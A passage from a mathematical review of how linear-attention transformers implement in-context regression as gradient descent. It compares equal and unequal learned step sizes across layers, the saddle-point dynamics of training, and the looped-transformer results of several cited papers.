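The integrand is never negative, so splitting the pair lowers the loss for every eigenvalue distribution except the trivial ones in which all nonzero eigenvalues equal $1/\eta$. So with noiseless linear labels and isotropic inputs, a constant schedule of two or more steps is never optimal.

How much the restriction costs depends on the length of the prompt. For general $r=d/n$ the semicircle is centred at $1+r$, so the best constant step is $1/(1+r)$ at every depth, by the same symmetry argument as before. The two-layer losses then compare as follows:

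| Examples per dimension | Loss, best equal steps | Loss, best unequal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.0158 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.00020 | 0.00010 |

With very long contexts, the eigenvalues cluster near 1, so one step size suits nearly all of them and equal steps add negligible loss in absolute terms. The ratio of the equal-step loss to the unequal-step loss does not shrink, though. For small $r$, the unequal-step loss is about $r^L$, and the equal-step loss is about 2 times that for two layers, 5 times for three and 14 times for four.

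Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) reach a matching conclusion about depth in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*. They find that one layer already achieves the lowest loss when inputs are isotropic and the number of examples per dimension is unlimited. The integral used here is their formula for $L$ equal steps. They give the one-layer loss as $(1+n/d)^{-2}$, but their formula yields $1/(1+n/d)$, which agrees with the value of one half at $n=d$.

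Li and colleagues assume contexts this long, with $n$ at least of order $d^2$ and $dL$, up to logarithmic factors. In their setting, a common step size is probably nearly as good as unequal ones, but the reason is the length of the context rather than the symmetry they cite.

### Why the best constant step can shrink with depth

Theorem 4.3 of the same paper gives a best step size of order $1/(nL)$, again up to logarithms. The factor $1/n$ appears because the paper's loss is a sum over the examples instead of a mean. With the mean loss used here, the step size is of order $1/L$, so doubling the number of layers halves each step. In the noiseless example, by contrast, the best constant step was $\tfrac12$ for any number of layers.

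The difference comes from the labels. Li and colleagues study classification, where $y$ is the sign of $w_\star\cdot x$ for a hidden unit vector $w_\star$. The linear model that best fits such labels has weights $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,w_\star$ and leaves a variance of $1-2/\pi$, about 0.36, that no linear model can explain. On a finite prompt, gradient descent fits part of this unexplained variance as if it were signal, so it is better to stop before the fit to the examples is complete.

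A short calculation shows how this determines the step size. Let $d$ be large and $n$ much larger still, so that every eigenvalue is close to 1, and start from $w_0=0$. Write $p_1=\prod_\ell(1-\eta_\ell)$ for the share of the initial error left after $L$ layers. The expected squared distance from the best linear weights is then approximately

$$\frac2\pi\,p_1^2+\left(1-\frac2\pi\right)\frac dn\,(1-p_1)^2 .$$

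The first term is signal that the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise that it has. Their sum is smallest when

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=\left(\frac\pi2-1\right)\frac dn ,$$

which is a small number but not zero. When the steps are small, $p_1$ is close to $e^{-\sum_\ell\eta_\ell}$, so the best $p_1$ fixes the sum of the step sizes, or the total distance travelled, at roughly $\log(n/d)$. More layers divide the same distance into smaller steps. With $n=10{,}000\,d$, the best constant step is 0.91 for 4 layers, 0.46 for 16, 0.14 for 64 and 0.037 for 256. The $1/L$ pattern is clear only once $L$ is well above $\log(n/d)$, which is about 9 here.

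In the control case, where labels are exactly linear, there is no unexplained variance, so the second term disappears and the best $p_1$ is zero. The best constant step in the same long contexts is then 1 at every depth. At $n=d$ it is $\tfrac12$, because the spread of the eigenvalues rules out a larger value. Stopping early has no benefit in either case, so the total distance grows in proportion to $L$. Bordelon and colleagues find a corresponding effect in their linear-attention model, where ordinary label noise lowers the best step size because early stopping acts as regularization.

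This supports the scaling in Theorem 4.3, with two reservations. First, Li and colleagues balance the two parts of an upper bound on the loss instead of minimizing the loss itself. This gives a total distance of $\frac12\log(n/d)$, about half the value above, and their notation omits constants and logarithms. Second, stopping early reduces the loss very little in this regime. At $n=10{,}000\,d$, taking a full step of 1 in every layer would raise the excess loss by less than 0.01%, so a trained model could end up far from the optimal step size with almost no increase in loss.

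Noise can even remove the advantage of unequal steps. Return to two layers and $n=d$, with linear labels plus independent noise whose variance is $c$ times that of the signal. The loss gains a term $c\int(1-p)^2/\lambda\,d\mu$ for fitted noise, and the best sum and product of the step sizes become

$$s=\frac{4+c}{(1+c)(3+c)},\qquad q=\frac{1}{(1+c)(3+c)} .$$

Two real step sizes with this sum and product exist only if $s^2\ge4q$, which requires $c$ to be at most about 0.43. Below that level, the best step sizes are unequal and move closer together as the noise increases. Above it, the minimizing polynomial has no real roots, so no two real step sizes can produce it, and the best real step sizes are equal.

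## Do separately trained layers learn equal or unequal step sizes?

With noiseless labels, the best step sizes for two or more layers are unequal. Whether training finds them depends on the layers' starting values. In theory, layers stay identical if they start with the same values and diverge otherwise. Measurements on trained transformers are consistent with unequal step sizes but don't isolate them, because the layers in the most informative experiments could also transform the input vectors. The clearest measurements come from a simpler network whose only trainable parameters are the step sizes.

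### Reading step sizes from a trained stack

One way to measure a step size is to look at the weights. If the training inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, theory suggests that the preconditioner in layer $\ell$ will be a multiple of the inverse covariance, $A_\ell=a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$. Multiplying $A_\ell$ by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ on both sides should then give $a_\ell I$, and the average diagonal entry of the result is the best estimate of $a_\ell$. Ahn and colleagues measure the quality of this fit with

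$$\mathrm{Dist}(M,I)=\min_\alpha\frac{\|M-\alpha I\|_F}{\|M\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is zero for $0.1\,I$ and for $10\,I$ alike. A small distance therefore means that the layer has a single step size, but it gives no information about the value.

The other way is to compare predictions, as von Oswald and colleagues do. They tune the step sizes of an explicit gradient method to minimize its own regression loss, then measure how closely its predictions match the trained stack's. A more direct test is possible in principle for linear attention with scalar step sizes. If the examples in a prompt are orthogonal and equally long, their covariance is $\lambda I$, and the share of error left after the last layer is exactly the residual polynomial $p(\lambda)$. Rescaling the inputs changes $\lambda$, which traces out the whole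 curve. Two steps of $\tfrac12$ give a curve that touches zero at $\lambda=2$ without crossing it, while steps of 1 and $\tfrac13$ give one that crosses zero at $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=3$.

Every ordering of the step sizes gives the same final predictions, so finding out which layer has which step size requires measuring the residuals between layers. In the hand-built construction, the $y$ row contains the residuals after every layer. If a residual along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks from $r$ to $r'$ in one layer, that layer's step size is $(1-r'/r)/\lambda$. In the earlier two-example prompt, the first layer reduced a residual from 2 to 0.4 where $\lambda=2$, which gives the correct step size, $(1-0.2)/2=0.4$. In a trained network the residuals may occupy other coordinates, so an experimenter would first have to locate them.

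Order-invariance also makes averages over training runs misleading. Suppose half the runs end with step sizes $(1,\tfrac13)$ and the other half with $(\tfrac13,1)$. Each layer's average is then $\tfrac23$, so the step sizes look equal although they differ in every run. Sorting the step sizes within each run before averaging avoids this problem.

Rescaling also makes it harder to read step sizes from the weights. Within one layer, only the product of the value scale and the key-query scale matters, so the step size has to be computed from both. But if a layer also shrinks the $x$ rows, the next layer needs larger weights to have the same effect. For example, suppose a long prompt has covariance $I$ and each layer multiplies the inputs by $I-\gamma\hat\Sigma$, where $\gamma=0.3$ and $\hat\Sigma$ is computed from the current inputs. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.49 after one layer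 and to 0.36 after two. A stack that removes exactly half of the remaining error in each of three layers then has weights corresponding to steps $\eta$ of 0.50, 1.02 and 1.40. The weights nearly triple, although the product $\eta\lambda$, which determines each layer's progress, is 0.5 in every layer.

### What theory and training give for several layers

Ahn and colleagues studied stacks in which every layer has the form of the construction, so the $x$ rows stay fixed and training can change only the matrices $A_\ell$. Their inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and their hidden vectors have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. The task is therefore equivalent to an isotropic one. In the coordinates $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$, the inputs and the hidden vector are both standard Gaussian, and the matrix $a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$ becomes the scalar step size $a_\ell$.

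They prove that the family of stacks with $A_\ell=a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$, where each layer has its own scalar $a_\ell$, contains points where the gradient of the training loss with respect to all entries of all the matrices is arbitrarily small. The proof uses the fact that, in the isotropic coordinates, rotating every input leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged. Any small change to one of the matrices therefore has the same first-order effect on the loss as the average of that change over all rotations, and this average is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. So training that begins inside the family doesn't need to leave it to reduce the loss. Since the loss keeps falling along this path but can't fall below zero, the gradient must become arbitrarily small somewhere along it.

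The theorem leaves open whether the scalars are equal and whether the near-stationary points are global minima. The proof also works for equal scalars. Ahn and colleagues show in a separate lemma that swapping two layers in this family doesn't change the loss, so if all $a_\ell$ start equal, every layer gets the same gradient and they stay equal. The same bound on the loss then yields near-stationary points with equal scalars. A near-stationary point can also be a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

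A second theorem shows that, for two layers, isotropic inputs and symmetric matrices, some pair of diagonal matrices $A_1,A_2$ achieves the global minimum of the loss. This allows a different step size for every coordinate in each layer, but the theorem doesn't determine any of them.

To see where training ends, Ahn and colleagues trained a three-layer stack on prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ were 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and each of five runs used a new random rotation. They initialized all three matrices with random Gaussian values and used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's update, on batches of 20,000 prompts. The loss fell almost to zero. The distance from $\Sigma^{1/2}A_\ell\Sigma^{1/2}$ to a multiple of the identity also fell, while the distance from $A_\ell$ itself stayed roughly constant. The layers had therefore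 learned the inverse covariance, so plain gradient descent does not describe them.

These results confirm the shape of the matrices but say little about the scalars, since the distance divides them out and heat maps are the form in which the trained matrices appear. A low loss doesn't settle the matter either. The formulas from the previous section apply here with $d/n=\tfrac14$, although they assume a large dimension and are only a rough guide at $d=5$. They give the following alternatives for three layers:

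| Schedule | Scalars $a_\ell$, in any order | Share of the initial loss left |
|---|---|---|
| Best equal steps | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 3.1% |
| Best unequal steps | 0.51, 0.80, 1.84 | 1.2% |

On a plot of the whole training run, both would look close to zero. The scalars themselves would be easy to tell apart, because the largest in the unequal schedule is more than three times the smallest. The layers also started with different scalars because the starting matrices were random, which makes these runs a suitable test.

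### When layers also transform their inputs

When layers can change the $x$ rows, the pattern is clearer but harder to interpret. von Oswald and colleagues trained such stacks on prompts with ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions, and compared them with plain gradient descent and with GD++. Each step of GD++ also replaces every input $x_j$ by $(I-\gamma XX^\top)x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the current inputs.

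The first experiment used a tied model that applied one layer twice. This model achieved a lower loss than two plain gradient steps, and its predictions became less similar to those of plain gradient descent as training went on. GD++ with a single $\eta$ and a single $\gamma$ matched the model almost perfectly. Averaging the trained weights with those of a hand-built GD++ layer, after correcting for scale, gave a model that still worked. This is good evidence that the trained layer and GD++ compute the same thing in the same way.

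To match a five-layer untied model, each step of GD++ needed its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$, for a total of ten tuned parameters. With these, the predictions of the model and GD++ agreed almost perfectly, and the loss was close to zero. Averaging their weights now failed for most random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to the scale ambiguity described above, which their correction did not remove because the scales of different layers affect one another. The predictions also agreed less closely on inputs far outside the training range.

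This is the most direct sign of unequal steps in a trained attention stack, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because a layer-specific $\gamma$ changes the inputs by a different amount in each layer. The example with steps of 0.50, 1.02 and 1.40 shows that layers with different values of $\eta$ can make the same progress. The need for separate rates rules out a stack that repeats one GD++ step, but the rates could differ either because the schedule is unequal or because they compensate for shrinking inputs.

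A comparison with a deeper tied model has the same problem. A ten-layer looped model did worse than the five-layer untied one, and von Oswald and colleagues conclude that layer-specific values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$ matter. Unequal step sizes alone could explain the ranking, but only by a tiny margin. With as many examples as dimensions, and in the limit of large dimension, five plain gradient steps at their best unequal sizes leave $\tfrac16$ (0.167) of the initial loss, while ten equal steps leave 0.176. The trained five-layer model has near-zero loss, so most of its advantage over plain gradient descent must come from transforming the inputs.

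The training procedure may also have influenced the schedule. To keep training stable in models with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped all values to the range from −10 to 10 after every layer. The best schedules for deep stacks produce large intermediate values. Clipping interferes with these values, so it probably favours milder schedules.

Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let their three-layer stack transform its inputs, this time with ten examples in five dimensions. The norms of the matrices grew with depth, $\|A_1\|\le\|A_2\|\le\|A_3\|$. They interpret this as small steps first and large steps last, and suggest that later layers can take larger steps because the inputs are better conditioned by then. But the learned transformation also shrinks the inputs, so the norms would grow somewhat even if every layer removed the same share of the error.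 The trend was less pronounced in their stack with fixed $x$ rows. That is compatible with either equal or unequal step sizes, because unequal steps can occur in any order when the inputs don't change.

There is even less evidence for standard architectures. Von Oswald and colleagues report that a model with twelve separate blocks, each with four linear attention heads and an MLP, closely resembled twelve steps of GD++. Bordelon and colleagues trained softmax models with separate layers, with and without MLPs, and found that greater depth lowered the loss. Many different step-size schedules could produce similar predictions or a lower loss, so neither result identifies the step size of any particular layer.

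### Equal starting values stay equal

Bordelon and colleagues derive the opposite result theoretically. They consider noiseless prompts whose covariance has fixed eigenvalues but a new random rotation each time. This prevents the weights from storing a useful preconditioner, so each layer has a scalar step size. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent on the training loss as the learning rate goes to zero, step sizes that all start at zero remain equal throughout training. The untied stack, with its learning rate multiplied by $L$, then behaves exactly like the looped model. In their simulations with power-law eigenvalues, the step sizes of all layers grow together.

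Step sizes that start equal stay equal during training because the loss is symmetric. For two layers, $\mathcal L(\eta_1,\eta_2)=\mathcal L(\eta_2,\eta_1)$, so whenever $\eta_1=\eta_2$, the loss has the same slope with respect to each step size. Training then changes both by the same amount. The same argument applies to any number of layers.

It says nothing, however, about whether the equal state is stable. The example with $n=d$ and two layers settles this. The calculation that follows is a derivation from the loss formula in the previous section, and Bordelon and colleagues do not report it. The best equal steps are $\tfrac12$ each and give a loss of 0.375. Changing both to $\tfrac12+\delta$ raises the loss to about $0.375+3\delta^2$. Moving them apart, to $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, keeps their sum at 1 and changes their product to $\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2$, so the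 loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=0.375-\varepsilon^2+14\varepsilon^4 .$$

For small $\varepsilon$ this is below 0.375. The equal point is therefore a saddle. It is the best choice among equal steps, but any small difference between the two layers' steps lowers the loss. With the sum held at 1, the loss is lowest at steps of about 0.69 and 0.31, where it is 0.357. If the sum can also change, the optimum is the one found before, with steps of 1 and $\tfrac13$ and a loss of $\tfrac13$.

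Gradient flow also determines how the difference develops. With $s=\eta_1+\eta_2$ and $q=\eta_1\eta_2$, subtracting the equations for the two step sizes gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\eta_1-\eta_2)=(\eta_1-\eta_2)\,(4-10s+28q).$$

When both steps are close to the same value $\eta$, the second factor is $4-20\eta+28\eta^2$, which is positive for every $\eta$, so a small difference grows from the start of training. The difference never changes sign, because a difference of zero would stay zero. Both slopes are zero only at the saddle and at the two orderings of the optimum. Training from any unequal start therefore ends at the optimum, and the layer with the larger initial step ends with the step of 1.

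The steps can take a while to separate. If they start at 0 and 0.001, their average reaches 0.45 after about 1.1 units of time, when they still differ by only about 0.0025. Near the saddle the difference grows like $e^t$, so it needs more than four further units to reach 0.2. The loss stays close to 0.375 for most of that time, and someone who stopped training on this plateau would conclude that the layers had learned equal steps.

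The same instability occurs in the setting of Bordelon and colleagues. Their loss weights the eigenvalues differently, but the previous section's argument for making two equal steps unequal holds for any weighting, apart from the trivial case of a single eigenvalue. Their balanced solution is correct when training starts balanced, but it is a saddle point of the untied stack's loss.

If each layer has only one trainable scalar, layers that start with equal step sizes stay equal, even when trained on random batches, because swapping two layers doesn't change the output for any prompt. Only rounding errors can break this equality. With full matrices, the gradient from a finite batch is not an exact multiple of the identity, so the matrices no longer commute and the layers receive slightly different updates. Transformers also normally start from random weights, so their step sizes already differ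 in magnitude, and often in sign, before training. A long training run on noiseless prompts should therefore produce unequal steps.

The prediction reverses when label noise is above the threshold found in the previous section. Equal step sizes are then a minimum, and training moves unequal step sizes closer together. So an experiment on learned step sizes has to control the noise as well as the starting values.

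### Training only the step sizes

Takabe and Wadayama measured learned step-size schedules under much simpler conditions. They used deep unfolding, which treats a fixed number of an algorithm's iterations as the layers of a network and trains the algorithm's parameters by backpropagation. Their algorithm was gradient descent on a quadratic loss, and the step sizes were its only parameters. For the main experiments, they drew a random Gaussian matrix $H$ with 1,200 rows and 300 columns and scaled it so that the eigenvalues of $H^\top H$ lay approximately between 1 and 9. They kept this matrix fixed while training the step sizes to minimize the average squared error over random starting points.

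Takabe and Wadayama trained the step sizes incrementally. They first trained a network with one step on 500 batches of 200 starting points. They then added a second step with an initial size of 0.3, trained both, and kept adding steps this way until the network reached its full length. This breaks the symmetry between the layers, because each new step size starts at 0.3 after training has already changed the earlier ones.

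The learned step sizes were unequal. For networks of six and 15 steps, five runs with different matrices and random seeds produced nearly the same step sizes once sorted. These were close to the Chebyshev steps for eigenvalues from 1 to 9, especially among the smaller steps. In their original order, the learned step sizes zigzagged between large and small. With 11 steps, the zigzag depended on the initial value of each new step. Imitating the incremental training gave a permutation of the 11 Chebyshev steps that reproduced this zigzag.

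The saddle calculation explains why the trained step sizes depend on where the second step starts. For this spectrum, the best single step is $\tfrac15$, and two steps of $\tfrac15$ form the saddle. The best pair is $\tfrac17$ and $\tfrac13$. Under gradient flow, the second step should end at $\tfrac17$ if it starts below the trained first step and at $\tfrac13$ if it starts above. Takabe and Wadayama tried starting the second step at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and found that the end point depended on the choice, as the symmetry of the loss would suggest.

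The small discrepancies from the Chebyshev steps are informative too. Chebyshev steps minimize the worst remaining error, whereas training minimized an average. The formula for the average-case optimum, applied to the eigenvalues of $H^\top H$, gives steps of $1/\big(5+4\cos\frac{k\pi}{L+1}\big)$. For six steps the two sets compare as follows:

| Criterion | Six step sizes, from smallest to largest |
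|---|---|
| Worst case (Chebyshev) | 0.113, 0.128, 0.166, 0.252, 0.460, 0.880 |
| Average case | 0.116, 0.133, 0.170, 0.243, 0.399, 0.716 |

The average-case and Chebyshev step sizes are nearly equal for the smallest steps and differ most for the largest, where the learned steps also departed from the Chebyshev steps. In theory, the largest remaining error is 0.082 for the average-case steps and 0.031 for the Chebyshev steps. Takabe and Wadayama measured 0.074 for the learned steps and 0.029 for the Chebyshev steps, while the best constant step leaves 0.262. Training apparently found the optimal steps for its objective. Consistent with this, a learned schedule of 15 steps had a slightly lower average error than the Chebyshev steps after 15 iterations, but it did worse when both schedules were repeated.

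The linear-attention transformer construction with scalar step sizes computes the same sequence of gradient steps, so the experiment shows that backpropagation can find unequal step sizes on the loss surface that such a transformer would have.

This experiment is not yet evidence about transformers, because its design imposed most of what a transformer would have to learn. Each layer had to be a gradient step and could not transform the inputs or use a different algorithm. Incremental training gave the layers different starting values and trained short networks before long ones, whereas a transformer's layers are usually trained all at once. The matrix also stayed the same throughout training. This matters little with 300 dimensions, since large random matrices of the same shape have almost identical spectra, but a transformer trained on ten-dimensional prompts has to use one schedule for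 spectra that vary considerably. If its layers can transform their inputs, as in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a transformer can also do better than equal gradient steps without using an unequal schedule.

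## What does a looped transformer learn when every step must be the same?

A looped transformer uses the same weights in all $L$ passes, so it cannot learn a different step size for each pass, as separately trained layers can. Training has to find a single matrix $A$ that works well when applied $L$ times. For very long prompts, theory predicts that this matrix is close to the inverse covariance of the inputs. For prompts of ordinary length, the answer is less simple, and the best shared matrix sometimes isn't a step size in the usual sense.

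### The loss for one shared matrix

Gatmiry and colleagues analysed this problem for linear attention on noiseless regression prompts with more examples than dimensions. The inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the hidden vectors have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. They fixed most of the weights at the construction's values, so training could change only $A$ and a vector $u$ that mixes the inputs into the values each layer sums. The best $u$ is zero, because its contribution to the prediction doesn't depend on $w_\star$ and can only add error.

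With $u=0$ they write the loss as

$$\mathcal L(A)=\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I-A^{1/2}\hat\Sigma A^{1/2}\right)^{2L}\right].$$

The eigenvalues of $A^{1/2}\hat\Sigma A^{1/2}$ replace the $\eta\lambda$ used for scalar step sizes. After $L$ passes, the squared error in a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ is therefore $(1-\mu)^{2L}$, and the trace sums these errors over all directions.

The square root requires a symmetric $A$, and even then the formula is exact only if $A$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The true loss is the expected sum of squared entries of $C=\Sigma^{-1/2}(I-\hat\Sigma A)^L\Sigma^{1/2}$, whereas the formula gives the expected trace of $C^2$, which can be smaller when $C$ isn't symmetric. The result about symmetric minimizers still holds, because the formula is exact at $A=\Sigma^{-1}$ and never overestimates the loss elsewhere. Any symmetric matrix that does at least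 as well as $\Sigma^{-1}$ therefore also has a small value in the formula, and the proof then applies to it.

If every prompt had covariance exactly $\Sigma$, the choice $A=\Sigma^{-1}$ would make every eigenvalue $\mu$ equal to 1 and remove the whole error in one pass. Real prompts deviate from $\Sigma$ because they contain a finite number of examples, and the later passes reduce the error that this deviation leaves behind. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best $A$ satisfies

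$$(1-c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\preceq A\preceq(1+c)\,\Sigma^{-1},\qquad c=8\left(\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\right)^{1/(2L)},$$

provided that $8Ld^2/\sqrt n\le 4^{-L}$. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the difference between the two matrices has no negative eigenvalues. As $n$ grows, $c$ tends to zero. In the coordinates where the inputs are isotropic, the looped model then has a single scalar step size close to 1.

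### Why gradient flow gets there

The proof begins with the average of $\hat\Sigma^k$ for each power $k$ up to $2L$. For Gaussian inputs, this average is a sum over all ways of pairing up the vectors in the product. Gatmiry and colleagues represent the pairings as graphs and count their cycles to show that each eigenvalue of the average is close to the $k$-th power of the corresponding eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

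They then expand $(I-A^{1/2}\hat\Sigma A^{1/2})^{2L}$ into powers and insert these estimates. The loss is approximately $\sum_i(1-\lambda_i)^{2L}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of $A^{1/2}\Sigma A^{1/2}$, which don't depend on the prompt. This sum is small only if every $\lambda_i$ is close to 1, which means $A$ is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$.

The remaining difficulty is that the loss isn't convex in $A$, so gradient flow might stop at a point that isn't a minimum. To rule this out for $\Sigma=I$, they prove a gradient-dominance condition,

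$$\|\nabla\mathcal L(A)\|^2\ \ge\ \tfrac1{16}\,\mathcal L(A)^{(2L-1)/L},$$

which holds as long as the loss is at least $16Ld\,4^L/\sqrt n$. Wherever the loss is above this floor, the gradient is nonzero, so the flow cannot stop there.

The unusual exponent comes from the shape of the loss around its minimum. With one dimension and unlimited examples, $A$ is a number $a$ and the loss is $\mathcal L = (1-a)^{2L}$. Its squared derivative is $4L^2(1-a)^{4L-2}$, which equals $4L^2\mathcal L^{(2L-1)/L}$. With several dimensions, the loss and the squared gradient both contain sums over directions, and Hölder's inequality relates the two sums.

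Along gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient. Integrating the condition then gives a time of order $\xi^{-(L-1)/L}$ for the loss to reach a value $\xi$. For $L=1$, the exponent in the condition is 1, so the loss decreases exponentially. For $L=5$, each tenfold reduction takes about 6.3 times as long as the one before it, because the curve $(1-a)^{10}$ is very flat near its minimum. In training, Gatmiry and colleagues also found that $A$ converged more slowly with more loops. The exception was one loop, where $A$ did not converge in their setup, and they do not explain why.

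### What the theorem demands of the prompt

The condition on $n$ rearranges to $n\ge 64L^2d^4\,16^L$. For ten-dimensional inputs and five loops, this is about $1.7\times10^{13}$ examples in every prompt. A sixth loop would multiply this number by about 23.

Even for a prompt this long, the bounds guarantee almost nothing. At the threshold, the constant $c$ equals 4, so the lower bound on $A$ is $-3\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which excludes nothing of interest. Bringing $c$ below 1 takes about $1.8\times10^{25}$ examples. The bound on the optimal loss is $8Ld^2\,4^L/\sqrt n$, which equals 1 at the threshold, compared with an initial loss of 10. On the same prompt, a single gradient step with the best step size would leave a loss of $d(d+1)/(n+d+1)$, or about $7\times10^{-12}$.

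The factor $4^L$ comes from the proof technique. Expanding an expression raised to the power $2L$ produces binomial coefficients with alternating signs, whose absolute values add up to $4^L$, or 1,024 for five loops. The terms nearly cancel, but a proof that bounds the error in each term separately has to add those errors up.

Training works with far fewer examples than the theorem assumes. In five dimensions, Gatmiry and colleagues found that the loss converged for every number of examples $n$ above 1, even when $n$ was smaller than the dimension. They also report that $A$ came very close to the identity, as the theorem predicts for long prompts when $\Sigma=I$.

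The second finding cannot be literally true of the best $A$ on short prompts. With $n=d=5$ and two loops, the exact moments of Gaussian covariance matrices give the loss for any multiple of the identity:

| Shared matrix $A$ | Loss after two loops, relative to the initial loss |
|---|---|
| $I$ | 6.4 |
| $0.42\,I$ (the best multiple) | 0.44 |

A looped model with $A=I$ would do much worse than one that always predicted zero. The trained $A$ probably appeared close to $I$ because of how distance was measured. Gatmiry and colleagues used the code of Ahn and colleagues, which ignores overall scale when it measures distance to the identity, so $0.42\,I$ also has distance zero. If Gatmiry and colleagues also used that measure, their result means that the trained layer uses the same step size in every direction, but not that the step size is 1.

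### Why looping appeared to cost nothing

The main experiments used ten-dimensional inputs with covariance $I$ and compared one layer looped $L$ times with a stack of $L$ separately trained layers. The two reached roughly the same loss, and more loops gave a lower loss. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that unequal steps are always better for noiseless linear labels, since only the stack can take unequal steps.

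The expected gap between equal and unequal steps depends on the length of the prompt. With 20 examples in ten dimensions, the exact moments give a remaining loss of 21% for two equal steps and 17% for two unequal ones. At five layers, the large-dimension formulas give 6.0% and 1.6%, though they are only a rough guide in as few as ten dimensions. The five-layer losses differ by nearly a factor of four, but both curves would end near the bottom of a plot that begins at the initial loss. With 100 examples, the same formulas give 0.02% and 0.0009%, which would be impossible to tell apart without a logarithmic axis.

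Training may also have left the stack near the saddle point where all step sizes are equal, even though each layer could learn its own. The stack would then perform about as well as a looped model.

The comparison is therefore evidence that one shared layer can achieve roughly the same loss as several separate layers in this setting, but only weak evidence that the separate layers learned equal steps.

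### Better bounds for the same loop

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) explicitly criticizes the original bound as weak. Gatmiry and colleagues guarantee only that training reaches a loss of order $d^{5/2}L\,4^L/\sqrt n$. One layer without looping achieves a loss of order $d^2/n$, which is lower for every choice of $n$, $d$ and $L$. The theorem therefore proves that training finds a multi-step algorithm, but not that the extra steps reduce the loss.

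Their repair avoids the term-by-term expansion by using the fact that, for long enough prompts, $\hat\Sigma$ is close to $I$ with high probability. Then $(I-\eta\hat\Sigma)^i$ is close to $(1-\eta)^iI$, which keeps the cancellation. The error can be large when $\hat\Sigma$ is far from $I$, but the probability of such a prompt falls exponentially with the size of the deviation, so these prompts contribute little to the average.

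For $L$ of order $\log d$, and $n$ of order $d$ up to logarithmic factors, they prove that gradient flow can bring the loss down to order

$$\left(\frac{L^2 d\log^2 d}{n}\right)^{L}.$$

The number of loops now appears in the exponent of $d/n$, so each extra loop helps once $n$ is large enough. They conclude that the looped model is asymptotically better than a single layer whenever $L\ge2$, and that on the order of $\log d$ loops are enough to make the loss smaller than any chosen power of $1/d$. For $d=10$ and $L=5$, the expression in brackets falls below 1 at about 1,300 examples if the hidden constant is 1. That is still more than experiments need, but ten orders of magnitude below the earlier requirement.

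The power of $d/n$ is also correct, since the exact loss with the best constant step scales the same way in long contexts. Huang and colleagues derive a training time of order $(d/\xi)^{(L-1)/L}/L^2$, which depends on the target loss $\xi$ in the same way as before.

Their main experiment with repeated steps uses a different kind of loop. A one-layer transformer adds its current estimate of $w_\star$ to the sequence as a new token, then uses the extended sequence to produce the next estimate. This is similar to chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps. The transformer is trained on the correct sequence of gradient-descent iterates, all computed with the same step size $\eta$, and learns to predict each next iterate, with $w_\star$ itself as the last target.

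From a suitable starting point, gradient flow brings the relevant block of key-query weights close to $I$ and the corresponding value block close to $-\eta I$, so the layer learns the step size $\eta$. But it copies $\eta$ from its training data, whereas the looped model of Gatmiry and colleagues is trained only on final answers and has to find the step size that works best over $L$ passes. The result of Huang and colleagues is thus strong evidence that training can store a given step size in a shared layer, but weaker evidence about which step size a looped model would learn from final answers alone.

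Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, remove the exponential requirement by leaving training out. They set the weights by hand and study a task closely related to regression. Given the examples and a number $\alpha$, the model has to output a vector $v$ whose product with $w_\star$ is $\alpha$, where $w_\star$ has length 1. With this choice of weights, each pass changes only the last row of the sequence, by exactly one gradient step. After $L$ passes the error is at most

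$$|\alpha|\,e^{-L/(2\kappa)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the examples in the prompt.

For Gaussian inputs, $\kappa$ stays below a constant if the number of examples grows in proportion to $d$, and the error then falls exponentially with the number of loops. The bound is quite loose. With $\kappa=4$ and 20 loops, it allows an error of 8% of $|\alpha|$, while gradient descent with the best constant step would leave less than 0.004%.

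Chen and colleagues present their model as more realistic because it doesn't require the distribution of the inputs to be known. This is true of the attention weights, which contain no inverse covariance, but less so of the step size, which still has to suit the scale of the prompt. Their definition also allows a different step size for each loop, outside the shared attention weights. Their theorem is about what such a looped transformer can compute, and it leaves open whether training would find these weights.

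### When the best shared step also turns

All these results treat the shared matrix as symmetric or as a multiple of the identity. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, shows that this assumption can exclude the best solution. For isotropic inputs he allows any square matrix $A$ and writes the loss as

$$\mathcal L(A)=\mathbb E\left\|\left(I-A^\top\hat\Sigma\right)^L\right\|_F^2 .$$

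The transpose is necessary because a layer with a nonsymmetric $A$ in its key-query weights takes a gradient step preconditioned by $A^\top$.

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part $K$, for which $K^\top=-K$. In two dimensions with two loops, Ott proves that the best $A$ is a multiple of the identity when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples. From 15 examples on, the best $A$ has the form

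$$A=\begin{bmatrix}a&k\\-k&a\end{bmatrix}$$

with a nonzero $k$, and its transpose is equally good.

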